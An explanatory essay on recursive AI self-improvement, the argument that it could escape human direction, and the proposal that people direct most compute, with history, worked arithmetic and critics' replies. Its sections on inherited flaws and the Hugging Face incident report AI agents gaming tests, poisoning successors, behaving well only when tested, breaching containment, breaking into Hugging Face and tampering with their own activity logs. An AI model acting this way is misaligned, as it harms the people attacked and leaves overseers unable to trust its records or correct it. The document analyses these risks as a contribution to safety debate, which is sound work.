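# Recursive self-improvement of AI and the proposal that people direct most compute

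## What self-improvement, compute and direction mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same for their own successors. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Huamani and Ortutay write that some leading AI companies use the term whenever AI helps to make better models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job without people. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it broadly in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where it covers everything from people still doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it. The broad sense is the better starting point because it leaves open how much of the work AI does.

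AI systems already do part of the research that produces the next generation of AI systems. They work faster than people do, and a company can run many copies at once. If they take over more of the research, each generation could arrive sooner than the last and be better at research. Some researchers conclude that the process could become too fast for people to understand or steer what happens between one model and the next. The hypothesis that it would keep accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability is called the "intelligence explosion". Other researchers call all of this speculative.

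The proposal is that people, rather than AI systems, should always direct most computing power. Computing power, or "compute", is the processing capacity of the chips on which AI runs, and engineers measure it in arithmetic operations or in hours of chip time. Nearly every stage of AI research uses compute, so the hope is that a rule about who directs the chips would also determine who directs the research. The rule would still let AI help develop AI, within a minority share of the compute.

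### From Good to Drexler

Early writing on self-improving machines discussed both adding hardware and who should control it, before any system could improve itself. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, predicted in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people would put a sufficiently good machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this could lead to utopia or to extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so people should give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) added that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that several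 would come into conflict.

The best-known statement of recursive self-improvement is Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines that were better than itself. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

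Even if a machine could design a better machine, Good's argument doesn't establish how much better the new one would be, how long the design would take, or how much equipment the first machine would need to test the design. Good knew that equipment was a problem. He estimated that simulating the neurons of a brain at ten dollars each might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that backers would offer more than about a hundred million pounds. He also said openly that the work was speculative and did not apologize for it.

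In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to explain how the explosion would work. He proposed a "seed AI", a system that its programmers design from the outset to understand and modify itself. He divided any process of improvement into an improver and the content it works on. In the growth of human culture, the improver is the brain, which stays roughly the same while knowledge accumulates and makes further knowledge easier to acquire. A seed AI would differ because its improvements would go back into the improver, so each gain in intelligence could reveal further gains.

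Yudkowsky expected this to happen in stages. At first, the AI helps no more than an optimising compiler (a program that turns human-written code into faster machine instructions). Next, it can improve a few of its own components. It then takes over a significant portion of the work, though the programmers' creativity still drives almost all of the progress. After that, the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. It then reaches parity with them, and at some later point progress can continue without any programmers. One reasonable way to judge where AI research stands in 2026 is to ask which of these stages it fits.

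On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky made a sharper claim in a post titled "Recursive Self-Improvement". According to the summary in *SEQ RERUN Recursive Self-Improvement*, a page on the forum LessWrong, a process that is good at developing other processes should, when applied to itself, either flatline or "FOOM", his word for sudden runaway growth. He considered progress at anything like the human pace very unlikely. Readers objected at once that computers had been helping to design computers for decades without any FOOM.

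Yudkowsky did not think that recursive self-improvement always leads to explosive growth. Suppose a system's ability, *y*, sets the rate of its own increase. If d*y*/d*t* = *y*², then *y* = 1/(*C* − *t*) for some constant *C*, and ability becomes infinite at the finite time *C*. If d*y*/d*t* = log *y*, ability grows only a little faster than linearly. Both rules appear in his remarks on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he also discusses the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart built tools to help people build tools. This loop was real, but it ran down because the tools did not speed up his engineering enough to sustain the next round.

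One part of the seed AI picture has not matched events so far. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages that shares the post's title, predicted that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks than for systems built for the purpose. Today's leading models are neural networks that nobody wrote as seed AI, so any self-improvement now under way is happening by a different route.

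*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), written for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, places recursive improvement in the AI research process rather than inside a single machine. K. Eric Drexler assumes that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks bit by bit. The parts of AI research that people still do by hand are human tasks, so people will automate and speed those up bit by bit too. No system has to rewrite itself, because stable tools build other stable tools and the research system as a whole improves. Drexler argues that an agent that transforms itself would be strictly harder to make, and so does not lie on the short path to an intelligence explosion.

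Drexler could point to researchers who, by 2017, were using automated search to find better network designs and training rules. But people still had to define the search space, and he expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

If Drexler is right, the word "self" is misleading, because the thing that improves itself may be a whole company, including its staff, models and chips. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, writes of software that can improve itself, and calls it a dream of computer scientists since their field began. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also asks what exactly the "self" is supposed to be. Whether people are inside the loop depends on where one draws the boundary of the "self".

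### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and works at OpenAI, has a pair of terms that help here. Recursion is weak when AI is an input to the making of better AI. It is strong when AI plans and builds its successor on its own. (Ball would restrict only strong recursion, an argument that belongs with the other proposals for limits.)

Weak recursion has many real examples. In the Los Angeles Times report, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, describes engineers using the last generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Engineers have done this for years.

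Strong recursion can only be illustrated with a hypothetical case. A company gives a model fifty thousand chips and a single instruction to produce a better model. The model picks the ideas, runs the experiments, trains a successor and tests it, then passes the chips and the instruction to that successor. No person makes a research decision between generations. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that systems capable of recursive self-improvement do not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

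In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Two readers could agree on every fact in the announcement and still disagree about whether self-improvement is happening, because they mean different things by the term. A reader with weak recursion in mind would say that it is, while a reader with strong recursion in mind would say that it is not, because people chose the tasks and supervised the work.

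Company statements can blur the line further. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", which sounds like strong recursion, but he added that the process was not yet fully automated. He said full automation might come by the end of the year and would come no later than 2027.

People also disagree about where self-improvement is heading, and better definitions will not settle that. Thickstun holds that efforts to have models train better models have so far brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sees weak recursion turning into strong recursion as AI does a rising share of the research at Anthropic.

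Yudkowsky also distinguished "weakly" from "strongly" self-improving processes, but he used a different test from Ball's. He asked whether improvements feed back into the intelligence of the improver, whereas Ball asks whether people still plan and run the work. A laboratory whose staff direct a steadily improving model therefore has some of Yudkowsky's strong feedback but only Ball's weak recursion.

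### How a laboratory makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Making one takes labour and compute, and the ratio between them varies greatly from step to step.

Somebody first has to choose what to try, such as a new network design, a different mix of training data or a change to the training method. This step is nearly all labour, and it may also be the hardest to hand over to AI. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, without a person approving each one.) The agents managed the engineering, but they were poor at choosing hypotheses and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. These results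 apply only to the agents of that summer, and later ones may do better.

The next step, writing the code, used to be almost entirely human labour, and AI has now taken over more of it than of any other step. Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the code the company merges into its software. This replaces labour with compute, because the model has to run on chips.

Researchers then run small experiments, training reduced versions of the model with and without the change and comparing them. They look for gains that seem likely to hold at full size. Each experiment uses much less compute than training the final model, but a laboratory runs a great many of them, and most ideas fail. People or agents design the experiments and interpret the results, and the rest of the work is computation on chips.

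The main training run is the step that most depends on compute. The model reads an enormous body of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it predicts the data better. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data:

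6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 4.2 million hours to finish the run, and ten thousand such chips would need about seventeen days. A fairly small team can monitor the run, and most of the important decisions come before it starts.

After the main training run, engineers train the model further on tasks. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. This method uses compute for both the attempts and the training, and labour for writing the problems and the programs that mark them. That labour matters because bad marking efficiently trains the model to do the wrong thing.

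Staff and automated tools then test the model to measure what it can do and look for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Running the tests takes compute, but it also takes judgement to decide what a worrying result means and, as the last step in the process, whether to release the model.

### Where the compute goes

A laboratory's chips have four main uses: experiments, final training runs, internal agents and serving customers. Training sets a model's parameters. The last two uses rely on inference, which means running the finished model to produce output.

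These uses compete for hardware, since a laboratory can move much of it from one use to another. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the training run above takes as many raw operations as generating 30 trillion tokens with the same model. A company could use that compute to train a new model or to run a vast amount of work by agents on the old one.

Internal agents make compute harder to account for because they run on chips and also start experiments that need more chips. In an invented example, a laboratory has 100,000 chips and devotes 40,000 to customers, 30,000 to experiments, 20,000 to a final training run and 10,000 to running internal agents. The agents launch experiments that use 20,000 of the 30,000 experiment chips. With this same allocation, the agents' share of compute is 10% if only the chips they run on are counted, 30% if the experiments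 they launch are included, and 50% if the customers' chips are also excluded from the total.

### Three senses of directing

The example relied on the assumption that an agent "directs" the experiments it launches. Whether it does depends on what "directing compute" means, and the phrase has at least three possible meanings.

One meaning of "direct" is ownership. A company buys or rents the chips and can switch them off. In this sense, people direct all of the compute in the invented laboratory, and would still do so under strong recursion until they lost the power to switch it off. Good's wish for a single machine under the United Nations concerned this kind of control. A rule that people must own most compute would restrict almost nothing that a laboratory now wants to do.

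Direction can also mean setting the goal. A researcher asks for a model that makes fewer errors in long calculations, and an agent works out which two hundred experiments to run. The person decides what the compute is for and leaves the agent to decide how to use it. Much of the work that Claude "leads" seems to fit this description. So does the work of the "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But a person can set a goal that leaves the agent little to decide, such as "Test whether this change lowers the error rate", or one that leaves it almost everything, such as "Build a better model".

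In the strictest sense, a person directs compute only by choosing the particular experiment or training run that uses it. This comes closest to what people probably imagine when they hear that humans should be in charge, and it would classify the two hundred experiments as AI-directed. But it also rules out human direction in cases that worry nobody. In the automated searches of 2017 that Drexler cites, people defined the search space and a program picked the individual trials, so in this sense people had stopped directing that compute years before anyone had a research agent.

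Under the proposal, directing compute has to mean something between owning it and approving every job, and how much human decision-making is enough depends on the rules for counting compute as human-directed. Drexler would have resisted the stricter readings. He distinguished participating in AI research from guiding and monitoring it, and held that people could guide and monitor from outside the central research loop without slowing it down. He thought basic AI research could be safe with relatively little human guidance, and that strong guidance belonged in the development of applications. Anyone who wants people to direct most compute because they might lose control of the research loop itself has to reject that view.

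## The case that AI could improve itself beyond human direction

Drexler thought that people could guide AI research from outside the loop without slowing it down. Other researchers expect that to stop working, and their argument has five premises:

1. AI systems can do the work of AI research.
2. More capable AI systems do that work better and faster.
3. The gains feed back, because the work produces more capable AI systems.
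4. People cannot review the work at the speed at which AI systems do it.
5. Flaws in the aims of one generation of AI can pass to the next.

If all five claims are true, people could lose the ability to direct what AI systems become. The claims about faster research and feedback concern how quickly AI improves. Inherited flaws could weaken human control at any speed, but faster research would make the problem worse by leaving people less time to review each generation and find its flaws before the next one inherits them.

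Two works from 2026 contain all five premises. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, relies heavily on the company's own records. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) came out on 28 September and has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They say that "preliminary evidence" suggests an intelligence explosion could happen and compress years of progress into months or less.

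### Can AI do the research?

The evidence is strongest for engineering. Besides counting how much code Claude writes, Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. Staff give the model code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would speed up 52-fold.

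Agents do less well when compared with experts' finished work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, cites PostTrainBench, a test in which an agent further trains a small, freely available model. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, while versions trained by professional researchers scored 51%.

Anthropic has also had agents work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured against the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week, or perhaps 80 hours of combined work. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, about ten times as long, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents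 designed every experiment themselves.

AI models are weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off on a detour, and had models suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, but the test favoured the models because the researcher had chosen badly in every case. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

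Clark thinks most progress in AI comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI may not need great ideas to build its successors. A small experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, is consistent with this view. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article published in Hindustan Times, reports that Karpathy spent months cutting the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours. He then handed the job to an agent, which cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes in a week. Karpathy had missed all of the agent's changes, though he found none of them particularly novel.

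This makes it plausible that AI could keep improving AI by patient tuning, but it doesn't establish that tuning would be enough to produce a successor that is better at everything, including research. Clark concedes that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas. Ten years ago AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, startled experts with its "Move 37". People still cite that move as the standard example of machine insight, which Clark considers weak evidence against his own view.

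### Copies and feedback

A laboratory that could automate a researcher could run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate how many by dividing the tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the tokens that a model uses on a task that would take a researcher one working day:

10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers

The estimate of 20 million AI researchers has a stated margin of error of about ten times in either direction, for a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The calculation assumes that AI systems reach the level of human experts while costing no more to run than today's systems, and it uses all of the inference compute, including what now serves customers. It does not estimate how much the extra workers would achieve. Twenty million researchers would often duplicate one another's work, and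 some problems have to be solved in order.

The feedback part of the argument goes back to Good and Yudkowsky. Chan and colleagues make it more specific by separating software from hardware. Manufacturing better chips and building data centres for them takes years, but a better model or training method can be used in further research almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, using roughly the chips a laboratory already has.

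They list four sources of friction. Discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Compute for experiments or data for training could run short. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up everything else. And some processes are slow, such as training runs, which can take three months or more.

In their growth model, progress accelerates only if the growing AI workforce more than offsets diminishing returns, and they describe the data behind their estimates as limited. They find the evidence on compute mixed, and have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold research back. They say automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They claim only that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion fits the existing evidence, which is considerably weaker than Good's "unquestionably".

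### Checking the work

Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as its staff and models produce more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is merged. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website and missed the rest.

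The journalist Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that there isn't enough human attention to monitor as many AI systems as companies hope to use for research. She notes that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. A 100-fold rise is easier from a small base, so this is better evidence that the share is growing than that it is large. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, reports that Dawn Song, one of the 22 authors, told the Wall Street Journal that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents because human ability alone is too limited.

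At the low end of the estimate above, AI would do two million researchers' worth of work a day. If a company had 4,000 staff who did nothing but check that work, each of them would have 500 days of research to check every day. In an eight-hour shift, they would have slightly less than a minute for each day of research.

People would check only a sample of the research, look closely at the most important decisions and leave the rest to AI reviewers. Human direction would then depend on whether those reviewers are reliable, and Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. A reviewer that is a copy of the model that did the work may well miss the same mistakes.

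The company could also make the research wait until people have checked it. Nothing technical prevents this, but proponents of the argument fear that competition will, because a laboratory that waits gives its rivals time to catch up. The premise that people cannot review the work at that speed is therefore partly about AI and partly about how much delay companies will tolerate. It would be much weaker if companies were willing to go slower.

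### Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

An AI system that helps to make its successor can affect it by choosing training data, writing the programs that grade its answers, and judging the results. Clark points out that it is surprisingly hard to train AI not to cheat, because cheating is sometimes the best way to pass a badly built test. Suppose a model has learned to put passing tests ahead of doing the task well. When it writes tests for its successor, it leaves in the sort of loophole it would use itself. Training then rewards the successor for exploiting the loophole, so the flaw is passed on without anyone, including the model, having planned it.

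Chan and colleagues describe a more sinister version in which a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, "poisons" the development of its successors. Clark adds that a model might behave well only when it recognises that people are testing it. Test results would then look good at every generation, and staff would have no reason to intervene.

Clark illustrates how small failures might build up. Suppose a method of aligning AI is 99.9% accurate and each generation loses the remaining 0.1%:

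0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.606

After 50 generations the accuracy is about 95%, and after 500 it is about 61%. The loss depends on the number of generations, not on how long they take. Fifty generations take 25 years if a laboratory makes a new one every six months, but less than a year if it makes one every week.

People could lose control of AI even if it improves slowly. Suppose a laboratory releases one model a year, each only modestly better than the last, and its pace of research never increases. At first the staff design the tests themselves. After five years they read reports on tests that the models designed, and after ten years none of them can tell whether a report is wrong. This could happen because, as Chan and colleagues mention, people who take less part in AI research lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems.

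I would not want the 61% to carry much weight, though. <br>

The arithmetic assumes that every generation loses the same fraction of its accuracy and that nobody repairs the damage. There is also no agreed way to measure whether alignment is "99.9% accurate". If people find and fix flaws between generations, accuracy does not have to fall. Slow progress gives them more time to do this, which makes the problem easier but does not remove it.

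Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes an argument that holds even without an intelligence explosion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to prevent its risks, and that companies must slow AI's progress so that safety work can catch up. The gap could widen even if AI improved only modestly, provided safety work moved more slowly still. Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

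Fast growth does not guarantee a loss of control. Anthropic describes a hopeful case in which models are well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to halt development if they can't find any. In its bad case, today's rare misbehaviour becomes more frequent and harder to understand with each generation of models. Anthropic admits that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to tell which case is happening.

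### The Hugging Face incident

The main example of AI agents acting outside their instructions at scale comes from July 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 internal agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained access to the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

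The attempted tampering matters most for human review. People who supervise agents rely on records of what the agents did, and if those records have been altered, a supervisor could check all of them and still be wrong. The coordination also matters, because a laboratory that tests its agents one at a time may learn little about what a thousand of them will do together.

But the agents were not improving themselves. They did not train a successor, and no flaw passed from one generation to the next. Chan and colleagues use the incident only to illustrate how AI systems might get past containment. The agents had also been working on hacking tasks, so their behaviour may not predict what agents would do if a laboratory asked them to tune a training run.

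Amodei sees the incident as a warning about more capable agents. Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, an investment newsletter, quotes his view that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment "could have caused catastrophic damage". He warns that within six to twelve months such agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast depends on capabilities improving while alignment does not. He has some reason to worry about that, since he says Anthropic has had less severe incidents of its own.

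### How confident are they?

In May 2026, Clark gave the best-known estimate, a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also reports a figure of 30% by 2027. Clark says he holds his view reluctantly and bases it mainly on public information. He did not expect such a system in 2026, and he thought a demonstration with a smaller model would probably come before one at the frontier.

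Clark's 60% forecast is only about whether AI will have this ability. It doesn't cover whether a company would use it, whether progress would then accelerate, or whether people would lose control. A person could accept his number and still think loss of control unlikely.

Anthropic is more cautious about full self-improvement. It considers three futures and thinks the evidence points towards the one in which AI does much of the work while people still set directions and judge results. It thinks a stall is unlikely and full recursive self-improvement is plausible, though "not inevitable". Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They note some "tentative extrapolations" in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028, but they do not estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion or a loss of control.

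Piper reports that Pachocki has written of a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in its title. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, calls the pursuit of full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

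Perhaps the most telling change of mind is Paul Christiano's. The safety researcher had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and to turn out safe, but in September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

These sources are less independent than they appear. Clark wrote the forecast, co-wrote *When AI builds itself* and is one of the 22 authors. Much of the evidence in all three works comes from the same benchmarks and company records.

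### Who gains from the warnings?

Some of the people issuing these warnings have money at stake. When Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* and called for the option of a pause, it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). The Economist's article suggests that any market leader would want its rivals to stop trying to catch up. A warning that a product may soon build its own successor also advertises the product. Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei "also reads as a positioning statement". When Anthropic announced a short wait before using new models to improve later ones, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Academics who issue warnings may also gain attention and standing.

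The usual reply is that the people involved seem sincere. The Economist's article takes this view of Anthropic's leaders, who had worried about AI escaping control for years before they had a company to take public. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) also notes that the researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the 22-author paper in a personal capacity. But sincerity is hard to judge from outside, and signing personally does not remove a financial interest.

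A better reply is that many people without a stake in these companies share the fear. Hinton and Bengio were among 400 scientists who called for tighter regulation of advanced AI in October 2026 (The News International, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*, 2026). Some of Anthropic's harshest critics think the company understates the danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and complains that Amodei wants to slow the car slightly when he ought to stop it. Someone with such a low opinion of the company is unlikely to be repeating its marketing.

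None of this shows whether the argument is true, and neither would a financial motive. The motive matters most where outsiders cannot check the evidence. Anyone can examine the public benchmarks behind Clark's forecast, but only Anthropic can see the records behind its claim that Claude leads 26% of its research. In some of Anthropic's internal studies, another Claude judged Claude's work.

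## The case that runaway self-improvement is speculative

Nobody has observed strong recursion, in which an AI system plans and builds its own successor without people. The companies that expect this agree that it has not happened yet. People who call runaway self-improvement speculative sometimes mean only that it has not happened, but they usually mean that it is unlikely, and a few mean that it cannot happen.

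Runaway self-improvement has not happened, but this alone does not settle whether it will. Researchers who expect an intelligence explosion think it will start only when AI becomes good enough at research, so they too would not expect to have seen one yet. A company whose models will be able to replace its researchers next year may look much the same today as a company whose models never will. The absence of an explosion would be stronger evidence against one if AI had done most of the research for several years and progress had stayed steady.

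Anyone who thinks runaway self-improvement is unlikely or impossible therefore has to say what would hold the loop back.

### Losses at every step

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks runaway self-improvement is unlikely. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he accepts that models already help to improve themselves, and he expects a year or more of rapid progress. But a runaway loop also requires that models keep producing better models, that each improvement be bigger than the last, and that the loop run without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

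One source of friction is the narrow range of research that AI can automate. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data. But a more accurate model is not always more useful to people, and a laboratory has to improve many things at once without making others worse. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the further training that follows the main run, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also remembers that "AutoML", the kind of automated search that Drexler cited, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

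Another is that extra agents help less and less. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a job gets when many workers share it. If a fraction *p* of the job can be split among *n* workers, the speed-up is:

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If agents can share 90% of a research project but the other 10% has to happen in sequence, ten agents make the project about 5.3 times as fast, a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, and ten thousand make it just under 10 times as fast. Lambert makes the same point about individual researchers, who gain a lot from running three or four agents. Some can get more out of thirty or forty, but very few could think of three hundred worthwhile tasks every day. Copies of one model also tend to come up with similar ideas. If Lambert is right, most of the 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would add very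 little.

The last source of friction Lambert lists is that people decide who gets the chips. He doesn't consider this a large obstacle, but he doubts that a company would set aside billions of dollars of compute for AI to run experiments entirely on its own. This friction depends on companies' choices, and the proposal that people direct most compute would make keeping people in control a requirement.

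A natural reply to the point about extra agents is that *p* may change. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, adds a limit on parallel research to the usual model of an intelligence explosion. The limit could delay an explosion, but advances in technology also raise the limit, so the outcome depends partly on how fast it rises. If better models reduced the sequential part of the project from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 100 times. Likewise, once a model can think of three hundred tasks a day, it no longer matters that a person can't. Lambert expects models to run into the same problem, but he gives less support for that claim.

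To rule out acceleration, Lambert also needs the losses to grow as the loop runs. If every generation of AI wasted half its effort, every step would take twice as long, but later steps could still be shorter than earlier ones. He says that more compute and more agents bring more loss and repetition, but he offers no measurement of this. Recent progress cannot settle the matter either because, as he points out, the start of an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, looks just like the start of an exponential one.

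Even if Lambert is right about the trend, he has argued only against an explosion. People could still lose control slowly.

### Hardware, data and real-world tests

Coming up with ideas faster doesn't make them faster to test. If an AI system thinks of a promising training method overnight, somebody still has to train a model with it and see how the model performs on real tasks, some of which take weeks.

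Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, comes closest to saying that runaway self-improvement cannot happen. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he calls it "nonsense" to think that AI will "magically" start producing better and better AI by itself. Programs have refined their own performance for decades, he says, but doing the research for a more powerful successor is much harder. A system would have to improve its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

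Bentley was commenting on a Chinese paper about how to reach "the last AI built by humans". The paper raises some of the same doubts. It says that the cost of developing and testing each new system could outweigh the benefit, and that researchers would need a reliable way to tell real improvement from a system exploiting weaknesses in its tests. In an earlier experiment described in the same article, an AI system had four rounds to improve a 30-billion-parameter language model and raised its benchmark scores only modestly.

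Bentley's list of requirements is more precise than the word "nonsense", and it supports a weaker conclusion. It implies that software cannot improve itself indefinitely while everything else stays the same. It doesn't rule out self-improvement by AI systems that design chips or have access to real-world tests. It also doesn't rule out a limited explosion on existing hardware, the kind Chan and colleagues consider, although compute may limit that too.

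Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has the most detailed reply on data and testing. It points out that AI research happens largely inside the data centre, so a company can watch its models do the research, see where they go wrong and build training tasks to correct them. Other kinds of work would need outside data, but perhaps not much if AI first discovered a way to learn from as few examples as people do. Such a method could well carry over to new fields. For example, the learning algorithm behind the program AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained only on chess plays Go badly.

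Forethought concedes that the need for new training data would slow progress. AI systems have learned today's methods from millions of human explanations and examples, and no such collection will exist for methods that AI invents. Data better than anything human experts can produce will also be harder to make. But these delays apply at every step. If it would otherwise take four months to get from human-level AI to something somewhat better, and one more month to reach superintelligence, a 50% delay would stretch the steps to six months and six weeks, and the second would still be much shorter than the first.

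This works for delays proportional to the length of a step, but not for fixed delays. If every new model needs three months of real-world tests, the same two steps take seven months and four months. However fast the research becomes, no later step can take less than three months. Bentley's point about exhaustive tests is much stronger if the tests take a fixed time, and stronger still if more capable systems need longer tests. A company could shorten the tests, but it would then know less about what it had built.

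Forethought also concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but far less data that shows good judgement about what to research.

### What counts as improvement

Salvaggio points out in Tech Policy Press in November 2026 that many of the recent gains are on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding, and that companies train their models on this sort of task. He accepts that the gains are real, but says it doesn't follow that models are improving in the other ways that exponential self-improvement would require.

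His main example is a report that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote for Anthropic that month. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

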